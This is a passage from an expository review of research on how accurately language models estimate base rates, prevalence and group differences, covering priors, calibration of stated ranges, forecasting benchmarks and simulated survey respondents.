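| 40% | 43% | 12.8 points | 16.6 points |

If the baseline uses the mean, its estimates for rare conditions are far too high. Even when none of the five people has the condition, it estimates one in seven. A model that answered 10% when the truth was 2% would be wrong by a factor of five, yet it would beat the baseline, because its error of eight points is smaller than the baseline's average error of 13.7. If the baseline uses the mode, it usually answers 0%, which is only two points off, and the same model would lose.

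The researchers probably followed the formula, in which case their error ratios and win rates don't overstate how well the models do on rare conditions. CRPS still does, because it scores the baseline's whole distribution, which depends on the flat prior. When the true rate is 2%, a sample of five people contains no cases 90% of the time, and the baseline's distribution then scores about 5.9 points. A model that answered "7%" with complete certainty would beat it with a lower score of 5, despite overstating the rate more than threefold.

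A baseline could start from the common knowledge that most diseases affect far fewer than half of people. With a prior of Beta(1, 9), for example, its average estimate would be 7% when the true rate is 2%, less than half the flat prior's 16%. But the result would then depend on whose common sense the researchers built in. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) considered comparing models with a baseline prior, but noted that choosing one is difficult and used a competitor with no prior. The choice of prior hardly matters for averages. The benchmark's flat prior for an average is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 316, and it would move the five-person estimate of weight by less than 0.1%.

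### The same model, worth one observation or 590

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, define a model's equivalent sample size as the smallest number of real observations a chosen algorithm needs to predict at least as well as the model. This number can vary greatly with the choice of algorithm. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of people in a 2021 American household survey, covering traits such as age, job, state, religion and family, and asked it to predict one more fact about each person. They compared its predictions with those of standard statistical methods that learned from the survey data.

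At 95% confidence, GPT-4 was worth at least 590 observations for predicting whether someone owned their home, at least 41 for drinking and at least 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, the researchers could not rule out that it was worth just one.

Despite that last result, GPT-4 may still have had some idea how many Americans smoke. As with the single-person questions in the ten-dataset benchmark, the best guess about an individual is usually "no", and an algorithm can learn to give that answer from one non-smoker. The figure for home ownership is large because the competing algorithm had to learn from scratch how age, marriage and income relate to owning a home, whereas Renda and colleagues' baseline only had to average five numbers. Gao and colleagues stress that the measure depends on the algorithm, the prompt and the prediction problem, so saying that a model "is worth 590 people" means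 very little without specifying all three.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, study surveys in which a model plays the respondents. A researcher can generate a million simulated answers for very little money, and the usual margin of error will shrink to almost nothing. In their illustration, 40% of real people would say yes but 60% of simulated ones do. With 1,000 simulated answers, the usual 95% interval would run from about 57% to 63%, which excludes the true figure. Adding more simulated respondents would reduce the random error but not the 20-point gap. Huang and colleagues use questions with known human answers to find how many simulated respondents a researcher can use before the intervals miss the true figure too often. That number is their measure of the model's worth.

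### Claimed and earned observations

A model's prior can be more useful when combined with data than when used in place of it. Suppose a model gives Beta(2, 18) for the share of a town's residents who have asthma, which is equivalent to 20 imaginary people, two of them with asthma. If a survey then finds six cases among 30 real people, the combined estimate is (2 + 6)/(20 + 30), or 16%, which lies between the model's 10% and the survey's 20%. In *OpenEstimate*, combining o4-mini's prior with five observations beat using the same five observations alone in over 70% of cases in all three domains. By thirty observations the advantage had mostly gone, and for salaries the prior did slightly more harm than good.

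This works only if the number of imaginary people behind the model's estimate is about the number of real people the estimate is worth. If the model had given Beta(200, 1800), the combined estimate would have been 10.1%, so the survey would have barely moved it from the model's 10%. Selby and colleagues measured both numbers for models from 2023 and 2024. They first asked the models for beta distributions on 25 made-up tasks in fields such as healthcare and marketing, and added α and β to get the number of imaginary observations behind each estimate. The totals were relatively low for Llama models and higher for GPT models, while the small Mistral 7B occasionally gave an α of 1,000 or higher.

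The researchers tested how many real observations the models' estimates were worth by asking for the typical December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities and comparing the answers with weather records. In many cases, two days of real data, the minimum the method allowed, were enough to give a better estimate than the model's. The models' estimates were slightly better for large cities, which presumably appear in more training text.

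Selby and colleagues also compared the models with six psychologists whom an earlier team had interviewed about the typical size of effects and correlations in their specialisms. Selby's team asked the models similar questions. For the difference between two groups, most models' estimates centred on a small effect of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4's centred on 0.5. For correlations, the models' distributions had little in common with the experts', and several had most of their probability at the two extremes. Telling a model to act as a specialist in a particular subfield made no noticeable difference.

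The comparison shows that these models did not reproduce expert opinion. The psychologists disagreed with one another, and so did the models. Because there was no ground truth, we can't tell from the comparison whether the psychologists or the models were closer to the facts.

Someone who gets the same figure from three chatbots learns little more than they would from one, because the chatbots may share mistakes learned from similar text. In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025), a study of patients with an aggressive brain cancer, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok supplied priors that a radiation oncologist judged sensible and that led to nearly the same conclusions. The paper notes that three human experts would be unlikely to agree so closely. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested whether models make the same errors. They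 asked two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, how strongly each of several traits predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house. The two models' errors had a correlation of at least 0.93, and averaging 20 answers from one model was no more accurate than using a single answer.

Zou and Liu also traced much of the shared error to a misunderstanding. The models estimated each trait's effect on its own, when the question was about its effect with the other traits held fixed. In 18 further problems, adding the models' estimates to small datasets clearly helped in six and hurt in four. These results are more mixed than o4-mini's, but the estimates were also compared with stronger alternatives than a flat prior.

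### Health rates from newer models

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a retest on base rates. It put 400 questions to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Like the older test, it used NHANES and Glassdoor, here two of four data sources, and computed statistics that do not appear in publications. Larger models did much better. The median error of Claude Opus 4.5 was about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. As in the older test, more reasoning did not consistently improve the estimates.

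An error of 23% would mean 2.3 points on a true rate of 10%, which is about what a sample of 80 people achieves. This probably overstates how accurate the models are on prevalence, because the questions also covered averages such as body mass index, where large percentage errors are unlikely. On the NHANES percentages, the median answer across all models was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. A model that answers 18% when the truth is 40% is off by 22 points, which is the standard error of a sample of five.

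These models' estimates of health percentages were too low, while those from Renda and colleagues' models tended to be too high across a mixture of averages and proportions. The difference may come from the questions or the models, but either way there is no safe rule for correcting a chatbot's figure up or down.

Hobor and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that always answered 50%, not with real samples. This baseline has the same weakness as a flat prior. The models beat it 97.5% of the time when the true rate was below 20%, but any answer under 50% would have beaten it too. When the true rate was above 50%, they beat it only 57.8% of the time.

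## Whether the stated range contains the true value

Hobor and colleagues also asked each model for a range that was 95% likely to contain the true value. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and only 9.5% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning produced wider ranges, but they were not noticeably more likely to contain the true value.

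The wording of the questions may explain part of the shortfall. One question asks for the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness, with "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, a confidence interval usually reflects only the error from surveying a sample instead of everyone. For a rate of 10% and 2,000 respondents, it runs from about 8.7% to 11.3%. A model could reasonably answer with that kind of interval, but the range would not account for uncertainty in the model's own estimate. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a "confidence interval" may get a range that is too narrow for the same reason.

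### Ants, pennies and powers of ten

This ambiguity hardly arises with questions that no survey could answer. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark drawn from the Science Olympiad, a school competition in which contestants estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten. One question asks how many pounds of ants there are on Earth, and the listed answer is 10¹¹, or 100 billion. For each question, a model gave the lowest and highest plausible power of ten at a specified confidence level. The researchers used 500 questions to tune their corrections and another 500 for testing.

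The main models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which were cheap at the time and have since been superseded. Their 99% ranges contained the true value 65% of the time on average. In GPT-4o mini's results, the requested confidence level made little difference.

| Requested confidence | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
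| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

A model that understood the request would miss a tenth as often at 99% as at 90%. GPT-4o mini missed about equally often.

For the last column, the researchers had the model answer with a single whole number and read the probability it gave to each possible answer. Starting with the most probable number, they added up the probabilities until the total passed the requested confidence, then took the range from the smallest to the largest number included. GPT-4o mini's probabilities evidently reflected much more doubt than its stated ranges. But Cruz and colleagues found that the same model's multiple-choice probabilities were much worse calibrated than the percentages it stated, so neither method is always better. Ordinary chatbot users can't see the probabilities.

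Some of the misses probably come from errors in the answer key. Another sample question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the listed answer is 10¹³. Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.9 square centimetres, so the answer should be roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would be right but would be scored as a miss. Such errors would lower coverage at every confidence level, so they may also contribute to the flat pattern in the table.

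### A penalty for missing and a penalty for width

Because a model can get perfect coverage with absurdly wide ranges, Epstein and colleagues also used the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972:

score = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value

The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. The accepted chance of a miss, α, is 0.1 for a 90% range and 0.01 for a 99% range. Lower scores are better. The scores below assume a true rate of 14%.

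| Range | Width | Distance to the truth | Score as a 90% range | Score as a 99% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13%–15% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5%–20% | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 9%–12% | 3 | 2 | 43 | 403 |
| 0%–100% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The factor 2/α makes honest reporting the best strategy. Raising the top of a 90% range by one point always adds one to the score, where lower is better, but it also subtracts 20 if the true value lies further up. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of that is more than one in 20. The same applies to lowering the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side and 90% in the middle.

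FermiEval scores a range by its width and its distance from the true value, both measured in powers of ten. At 99% confidence, each power of ten by which a range misses adds 200 points, and GPT-4o mini's average score was 238. Its ranges missed 36% of the time, so those misses must have been off by about three powers of ten on average, a factor of a thousand. A few very large misses could account for much of that average.

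### Why the ranges come out too narrow

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has "tunnel vision". In their theory, it has learned enough to support a broad distribution of possible answers, but each time someone asks, it reasons from a randomly placed slice of that distribution as if the slice were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range covers 99% of the slice, or about 64% of the full distribution, and a 90% range covers 58.5%. Coverage would barely rise with the requested confidence, which is roughly what happened.

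If the theory is right, someone could correct the range by asking the same question many times in separate conversations, which would give slices from different places. For a 90% range, they would take the 5th percentile of all the lower ends and the 95th percentile of all the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this method converges on the correct range whatever the size of the slice, but they do not test it on a model.

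The proof assumes that the full distribution is sound. Hobor and colleagues' models tended to put American health percentages far too low, which suggests that the whole distribution was often shifted too low. Asking repeatedly would not fix that, and averaging repeated answers did not help in Zou and Liu's test.

Training may also explain the overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On multiple-choice questions, the average calibration error was about 6 percentage points before this training and 19 after it, and the chat format raised it to 22. Models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from a user, by an average of 18 points when they stated their confidence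 as a percentage. The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer back to it as the user's, which improved calibration, but they did not test this with ranges.

### Widening ranges with known answers

Conformal adjustment corrects a model's ranges without changing the model or explaining its errors. Suppose someone wants a 90% range for a disease's prevalence and already knows the true prevalence of 19 similar diseases.

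1. They ask the model for a 90% range for each of the 19.
2. They measure how far each true rate lies outside its range. If it lies inside, the distance to the nearer end counts as a negative number.
3. They sort the 19 distances from smallest to largest and take the 18th, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18.
4. They extend the range for the new disease by that distance at both ends.

If the 18th distance is six points, a range of 10% to 14% becomes 4% to 20%. The method works because, if the new disease is just like the others, its distance is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when all the distances are ranked together. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th of the known distances, in which case the extended range contains the true value.

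On FermiEval, this adjustment brought every main model close to the requested coverage and cut the average score for 99% ranges by 59%. But the adjusted scores were still above 100, so either the ranges were dozens of powers of ten wide or the few remaining misses were very large.

Hobor and colleagues also got close to 95% coverage in most cases, using a version that multiplies the width of a range instead of adding a fixed amount. They say the typical correction makes ranges two to five times as wide, but by their formula the new range extends two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate, which makes it four to ten times as wide. An estimate of 20% with a range of 18% to 22% would get a new range of 12% to 28% at the low end of the correction and 0% to 40% at the high end, which is too wide to settle most arguments.

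Making this correction for a single contested question requires a set of comparable questions with known answers. A 95% range needs at least 19 of them and a 99% range at least 99, because with fewer, the ranked list of misses is too short to include the position the correction uses. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15, which is slightly too few to guarantee 95%. Comparable questions are also hard to find. The easiest answers to collect are published rates, but the model may have memorized them, so its misses on them will tend to be smaller than its error on an unpublished figure. Two opponents could also choose different sets of questions and get different ranges, which is the reference class problem again, applied to questions instead of people.

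### Contradictions about birds

Researchers can detect some errors without knowing the true values. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know* (2026) asked six models how many species there are in various groups of birds. Biologists sort species into genera and genera into families, so a genus can't have more species than its family. If a model gives 50 species for a genus of hawks in one conversation and 40 for the whole hawk family in another, at least one figure must be wrong.

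For each group, the models gave a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile. By a model's estimate, the true value has a 10% chance of being below the 10th percentile and an 80% chance of being between the 10th and the 90th. The 50th is its middle estimate. Each question had its own session so that one answer could not influence another. The author reports that the weaker models gave some inconsistent group sizes.

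The author then compared the answers with a standard list of the world's birds. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent and right in 22 of 28 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 was in 19. Sonnet was better calibrated on groups whose classification is settled, while Opus did better on disputed ones such as *Accipiter*, a hawk genus that biologists have been revising. With 54 questions per model, these differences could easily be luck, and the author estimates that it would take more than 3,000 to tell Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 apart. The author also doubts whether the models fully understood the percentiles. The list includes extinct species, and estimates tended to be too low for groups that contain them, so the models may have been counting a different set of birds.

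Base rates can be checked for consistency in the same way. The share of adults with severe depression can't exceed the share with any depression, and the rate for all adults must lie between the rates for men and women. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because a model that halved every true rate would also pass.

### Forecasters who look things up

These results seem at odds with AI's success in forecasting. Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference from zero that could easily be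 due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that in late August AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. Some of the questions come from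 prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current price. *The Copier Line* calculates that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat that price.

A model can match strong human forecasters without giving well-calibrated ranges, because people can be overconfident too. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges for 1,000 quantities, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, and let them search about 320,000 news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true value most often, 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's did so least often, at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and all the models tended to give wider ranges where their errors were larger.

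Even these figures may overstate the models' forecasting ability, since one sample question asks about a climate finance target that governments had already agreed on in November 2024. Coverage fell to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the researchers did not specify a confidence level. A user who asks only for "a range" will probably get an even narrower one.

### From future events to prevalence

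Both 2026 tests of ranges included Claude Opus 4.5. When Qin and Andriushchenko gave it background information on each question, its 90% ranges for future quantities contained the true value 65% to 73% of the time, depending on how long it reasoned. Its 95% ranges for Hobor and colleagues' population statistics contained the true value only 43% of the time. The tests differed in both prompts and subjects, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that skill with future quantities carries over fully to population statistics.

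There is reason to expect forecasting results to carry over somewhat to base rate estimates, since forecasters often start from a base rate. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that models may have an advantage over people on questions drawn from official data series, because these involve looking up figures and establishing how often things happen. In spring 2026, the Metaculus AI team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions, although there were only 21 such questions.

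However, the leading forecasting systems work very differently from a chatbot answering a one-line question. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament for AI systems, runs several kinds of search in parallel, examines the web pages that will settle the question, and combines the results of multiple runs. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are only about six months behind these specialized systems, so the difference may not last.

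The difference in feedback is harder to overcome. Future events eventually happen, so developers can find out which methods work. A tournament question also specifies in advance what will count as the answer, but the parties to a dispute over prevalence often disagree about that. Even an excellent forecaster asked for the child poverty rate would have to choose between the official and supplemental measures.

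Search also seems to help less with estimating prevalence than with forecasting. It improved coverage in Qin and Andriushchenko's test, especially for weaker models. But when Hobor and colleagues let models search the web for 25 questions from each of their four datasets, the estimate with search was more accurate only 39.8% of the time, and 25% of the time on American health data. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled. GPT-5.2 appeared to benefit, but the sample was too small to be sure. Search probably helps more with forecasting because news articles often contain a recent value of the quantity being forecast. Nobody had published the statistics that Hobor and colleagues asked about, so a search would tend to find a figure for some other group.

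Alexander leaves open how far forecasting skill extends to less traditional questions. A direct test for prevalence would be simple. The Census Bureau publishes new poverty rates every September, so researchers could ask the best forecasting systems in August for 90% ranges for the whole country and for groups that seldom make the news.

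## Estimates of what different groups are like

Many contested figures are comparisons between groups, such as the supporters of two parties or the people of two countries. Comparisons are harder to get right than single rates, because small errors in opposite directions can reverse them. If the true rates are 10% and 14% and a model estimates 13% and 11%, each estimate is off by three points, but the model gives the wrong group the higher rate.

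### How people misjudge the size of groups

People themselves make large errors on such questions. In YouGov polls, Americans guessed on average that 30% of adults are gay or lesbian and 21% are transgender, when the true shares were about 3% and 0.6%. In spring 2025, YouGov put similar questions to 3,906 Americans, who again greatly overestimated the size of small groups.

*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the error in people's estimates of group sizes to a general habit. People who are unsure about a proportion move their answer towards what they would expect of a typical proportion, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. Journalists and political scientists have often blamed prejudice or news coverage instead. The habit explained 100,170 estimates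 from 22 countries far better than theories about particular groups did. People also made the same errors about groups with no political significance, such as Americans who own a washing machine.

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, give a formula for this rescaling. It uses odds, which are the share of people who have a property divided by the share who do not:

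estimated odds = (true odds)ʷ × (typical odds)¹⁻ʷ

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1. At 1 people report the true share, and at 0 they report the typical proportion whatever the true share is. Suppose *w* is 0.25 and the typical proportion is 50%, so its odds are 1 and drop out of the formula. For gay and lesbian adults, the true odds are 3/97, or 0.031. Raising this to the power of 0.25 gives odds of 0.42, which correspond to a share of 0.42/1.42, or 30%.

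The table uses the same weight for other groups. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (Eminente, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) cites the guesses for Asian and Black Americans.

| Group | True share | Formula's estimate | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.6% | 22% | 21% |
| Gay or lesbian | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual | 4% | 31% | 29% |
| Asian | 6% | 33% | 29% |
| Black | 12% | 38% | 41% |

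The weight of 0.25 was chosen to fit these guesses, but it fits all five, even though the largest group is twenty times the size of the smallest. With this weight, the predicted guess for a group that makes up 90% of the population would be 63%.

Landy and colleagues fitted the formula to a 2014 poll in 14 countries. People's guesses typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points and from the formula's predictions by 6. In every country, people overestimated the share of immigrants, sometimes by a factor of eight. But in most countries the guesses were lower than the formula predicted for a group of that size, which counts against the theory that fear of immigrants inflates the guesses.

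*The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) objects that minorities also stand out in perception and memory. Participants who saw displays in which 45% of the faces were Black estimated the share at more than 50%. Rescaling can pull an estimate towards the typical value but not past it, so it cannot explain estimates above 50% if people expect a minority to be at most half of a population. Participants also overestimated Black faces more than White faces when each made up a quarter of the display. *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, 2022) had already disputed this second result, which then rested on a single experiment, but Kardosh and Sklar cite a preregistered replication. They accept that rescaling probably contributes too.

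News coverage may also influence people's estimates. In Eminente and colleagues' survey of 866 Americans, white respondents who noticed more coverage of people of colour were more likely to overestimate that group's share of the national population. However, people who followed the news often were less likely to overestimate it, and neither correlation establishes causation.

If language models also pulled their estimates toward 50%, they would distort comparisons between groups. With a weight of 0.25 on the log-odds of the true rate, rates of 2% and 10% would become 27% and 37%, so the second would look about a third higher than the first instead of five times as high.

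There does not seem to be a direct test of whether models pull their estimates towards 50%, and the indirect evidence does not suggest that they do. The models Hobor and colleagues tested typically put health percentages much too low, and further from 50% than the true values, though they could still be pulling their answers towards some lower value. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used models to infer people's ethnic or religious group from names in national voter files, then added up the results. Gemini 3.0 Flash came within half a percentage point of the census for Hindus and Muslims in India. In Uganda, the models tended to overestimate the three largest groups, probably because they assigned ambiguous names to the biggest categories. This is the opposite of the human error. But the models in this experiment only classified names, and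 were never asked to estimate a group's share of the population.

Researchers could easily run a direct test by asking a model without web access to estimate the sizes of the groups in YouGov's polls, then plotting the log of its estimated odds against the log of the true odds. A slope of 1 would mean no rescaling, and a slope of about 0.25 would mean the model errs as much as people do. The test would need to include some obscure groups, since a model may have memorized the census shares of familiar ones.

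### Exaggerating the gap between parties

Another habit would exaggerate the differences between groups. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a group by what sets it apart, a shortcut called the representativeness heuristic. For example, only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but it seems typically Irish because fewer than 2% of people worldwide have it.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models exaggerate differences between Republicans and Democrats. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. One asks respondents to place themselves on a scale from 1, for a government health insurance plan, to 7, for private insurance. The survey also asks where each party stands on the same scale, and the researchers put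 this second question to six models. They measured exaggeration with a number, γ:

answer for Republicans = Republican average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

The averages come from where each party's supporters placed themselves. Suppose Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3. A model that places the Republican Party at 5 has a γ of 0. At 6 it overshoots by half the real two-point gap, so γ is 0.5, and at 7 it overshoots by the whole gap, so γ is 1. A negative γ means the model makes Republicans look too much like Democrats.

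Human respondents also exaggerated, with an average γ of 0.44. All six models, which are now old, exaggerated more. Their γ ranged from 0.59 for the small Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. On a questionnaire about moral values, the models' exaggeration was generally milder, and Llama 3 8B's γ was negative.

These averages are unstable because γ divides the model's error by the real gap. If the parties' supporters differ by only 0.2 points and the model overshoots by 0.4, γ is 2, even though the error is trivial. For three of the six models, the standard deviation of γ across the ten questions was more than twice its average.

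The models also placed the party itself, while the true values describe its supporters, whose views can be less extreme than the party's platform. An answer of 6 might be a fair description of Republican politicians even if Republican voters average 5. The comparison with human respondents is fairer because they also placed the party, but a model may know more about party platforms than they do. Asking the models what percentage of Republicans would choose each point on the scale would have been more informative about base rates.

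Jeoung and colleagues also tested whether a warning that explains the heuristic helps, using a second measure, κ. They found the answer that most distinguished a model's Republicans from its Democrats, calculated how many times more often the model gave it for Republicans than for Democrats, and divided this by the share of real Republicans who chose it. A high κ means that the model relies on a distinctive answer that few real Republicans give. On the election questions, GPT-4's κ was 115, compared with 18 for the survey. It fell to 27 with the warning, and to 33 when the prompt only asked for reasons. The warning lowered κ for the four models with the highest values but raised Llama 3 8B's from 11 to 17, so it is not a safe fix for every model.

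### Asking for a rate and simulating respondents

Most research on how well models represent groups has the models answer as individual survey respondents instead of asking them for rates. This method can distort differences between groups even if the model's estimates of the rates are exact. Suppose 60% of one group and 80% of another support a policy. A model that always gives the most likely answer will have everyone in both groups support it, so the 20-point difference disappears. If the true rates are 45% and 55%, the same model will produce 0% and 100%, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. Real models are usually less extreme, but GPT-4o mini came close to always giving the most likely answer when it simulated Americans' political opinions.

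A bad simulation is therefore only weak evidence that a model would give wrong rates if asked directly. But a model is unlikely to reproduce the real pattern of differences without having learned it, so a good simulation is stronger evidence that its rates would be right.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, gave six models profiles of 978 people from a national survey and compared the simulated answers to 20 questions with the real ones. The models made groups look too similar, portraying the less concerned groups as more worried about the climate than they are and the more concerned groups as less worried. Jeoung and colleagues found the reverse for political parties, though the two experiments differed in method and subject.

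Kim and colleagues also looked at combinations of traits. The models seemed to apply the same difference between men and women to every racial group, which matched the survey for White and Hispanic Americans but not for Black Americans. Comparing men with women, and separately Black people with White people, could miss this error. For instance, if women are 10 points more concerned than men in a large group but 10 points less concerned in a small one, a model that assumes women are 10 points more concerned in both will look nearly right for women overall but will get the small group's gap wrong by 20 points.

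But the survey's own figures for such combinations are imprecise. If 12% of the 978 respondents were Black, there would be about 59 Black men and 59 Black women, and sampling error alone would typically shift the measured difference between them on a yes-or-no question by about nine percentage points. The researchers are suitably cautious in writing only that the models "may misrepresent" Black Americans.

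### Right on average, wrong about the groups

*Population Fidelity* separates three ways of getting groups wrong. The table shows them for three groups of equal size.

| Group | True rate | No differences | Doubled differences | Misplaced differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

All three sets of estimates have the correct overall average of 40% and an average error of 13.3 points per group, so a test that measured only accuracy would score them the same. The framework therefore also scores whether the differences between groups are the right size and whether the right pairs of groups resemble each other.

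The data come from the World Values Survey and cover happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The researchers divided respondents in five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They tested six open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and included two sets of answers from the older Mixtral 8x7B. Each of the 164 combinations is one version of a model answering one question by one method.

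The survey's overall average matched or beat the models in all but seven of the 164 combinations. Its accuracy score was between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, while the models' median was 0.83. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.83 would mean an average error of 17 percentage points. In 96 of the combinations, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on German or Mexican survey answers, which did not improve their overall scores on average.

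The scores for which groups resemble each other were much worse, with a median of 0.06, where 1 is perfect. These scores do not depend on beating the overall average. Among the 52 combinations that used the newer models as released, 43 made the differences between groups too small and nine made them too large. Only one of those nine scored above 0.1 for putting the differences between the right groups, so spreading a model's estimates further apart would not be enough to fix them.

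A model can get a perfect score for resemblance with the groups in the wrong order, because the score depends on the distances between groups. For example, a model that answered 60%, 40% and 20% for the groups in the table would score perfectly on resemblance but lose points for accuracy.

### Countries in reverse order

Such reversals do happen. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) simulated respondents to the European Social Survey, with 685 people from each of 30 countries answering 42 questions. Wang used two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The results below are for Qwen, which did better.

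For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the real and simulated country averages. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly, and −1 means the simulated order is backwards. The median was 0.44. Questions about trust in the police, parliament and the courts had the highest correlations, at nearly 0.80. But 11 questions had negative correlations. The lowest was −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

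Ten of those 11 questions had scales that ran in the opposite direction to the question, and the prompt gave only a range of numbers. When Wang labelled the ends of the scale in words, the reversals largely disappeared. The model evidently had some information about which countries were more tolerant but applied the scale backwards. Asking directly for a percentage avoids this problem, because a higher percentage always means a larger share of people.

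Nearly all of the model's success came from the name of the country. With only a person's sex, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and adding more facts, such as education, income and politics, did not raise it further. Within countries, the model could barely tell people apart. Its answers correlated at only about 0.03 with real people's answers, whereas a simple statistical model with five demographic facts reached 0.21.

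Wang suggests that the model may have learned what people commonly say about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves. This would explain why it did well on trust in institutions, which commentators discuss frequently, and badly on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. The data cannot confirm this explanation, because a country's reputation often matches its survey results.

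Wang also tried a much simpler method, estimating each country's result by averaging the real results of its neighbours in the same region. This ranked countries about as well as the model did and came closer to the actual values on 41 of the 42 questions. Its typical error was 5.6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18% for the model. For a country without a survey, averaging its neighbours' results might therefore be more accurate than simulating its people, at least with a small model.

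When Wang put every country and question into one calculation, the correlation was 0.82, nearly twice the median for single questions. Reported alone, that figure could have hidden the lower correlations for single questions. Some questions have answers from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4, so a model can get a high combined correlation just by giving bigger numbers on longer scales, even if its estimates don't reflect any real differences between countries.

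### Disease by race and sex

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), the earliest benchmark for disease prevalence across demographic groups, counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial groups and sexes in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text used to train models. It then ranked the groups for each disease by how much probability various models gave to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", rather than by asking the models to state a rate.

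The models' rankings followed the associations in the text, regardless of model size, and differed substantially from real prevalence. This fits the worry that models learn how often people write about something instead of how common it is. However, the counts were crude, because the researchers could not reliably separate "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells". The software for doing so was too slow for that much text. The comparison with real prevalence covers only 15 of the benchmark's 89 diseases, because consistent official figures were not available for the rest.

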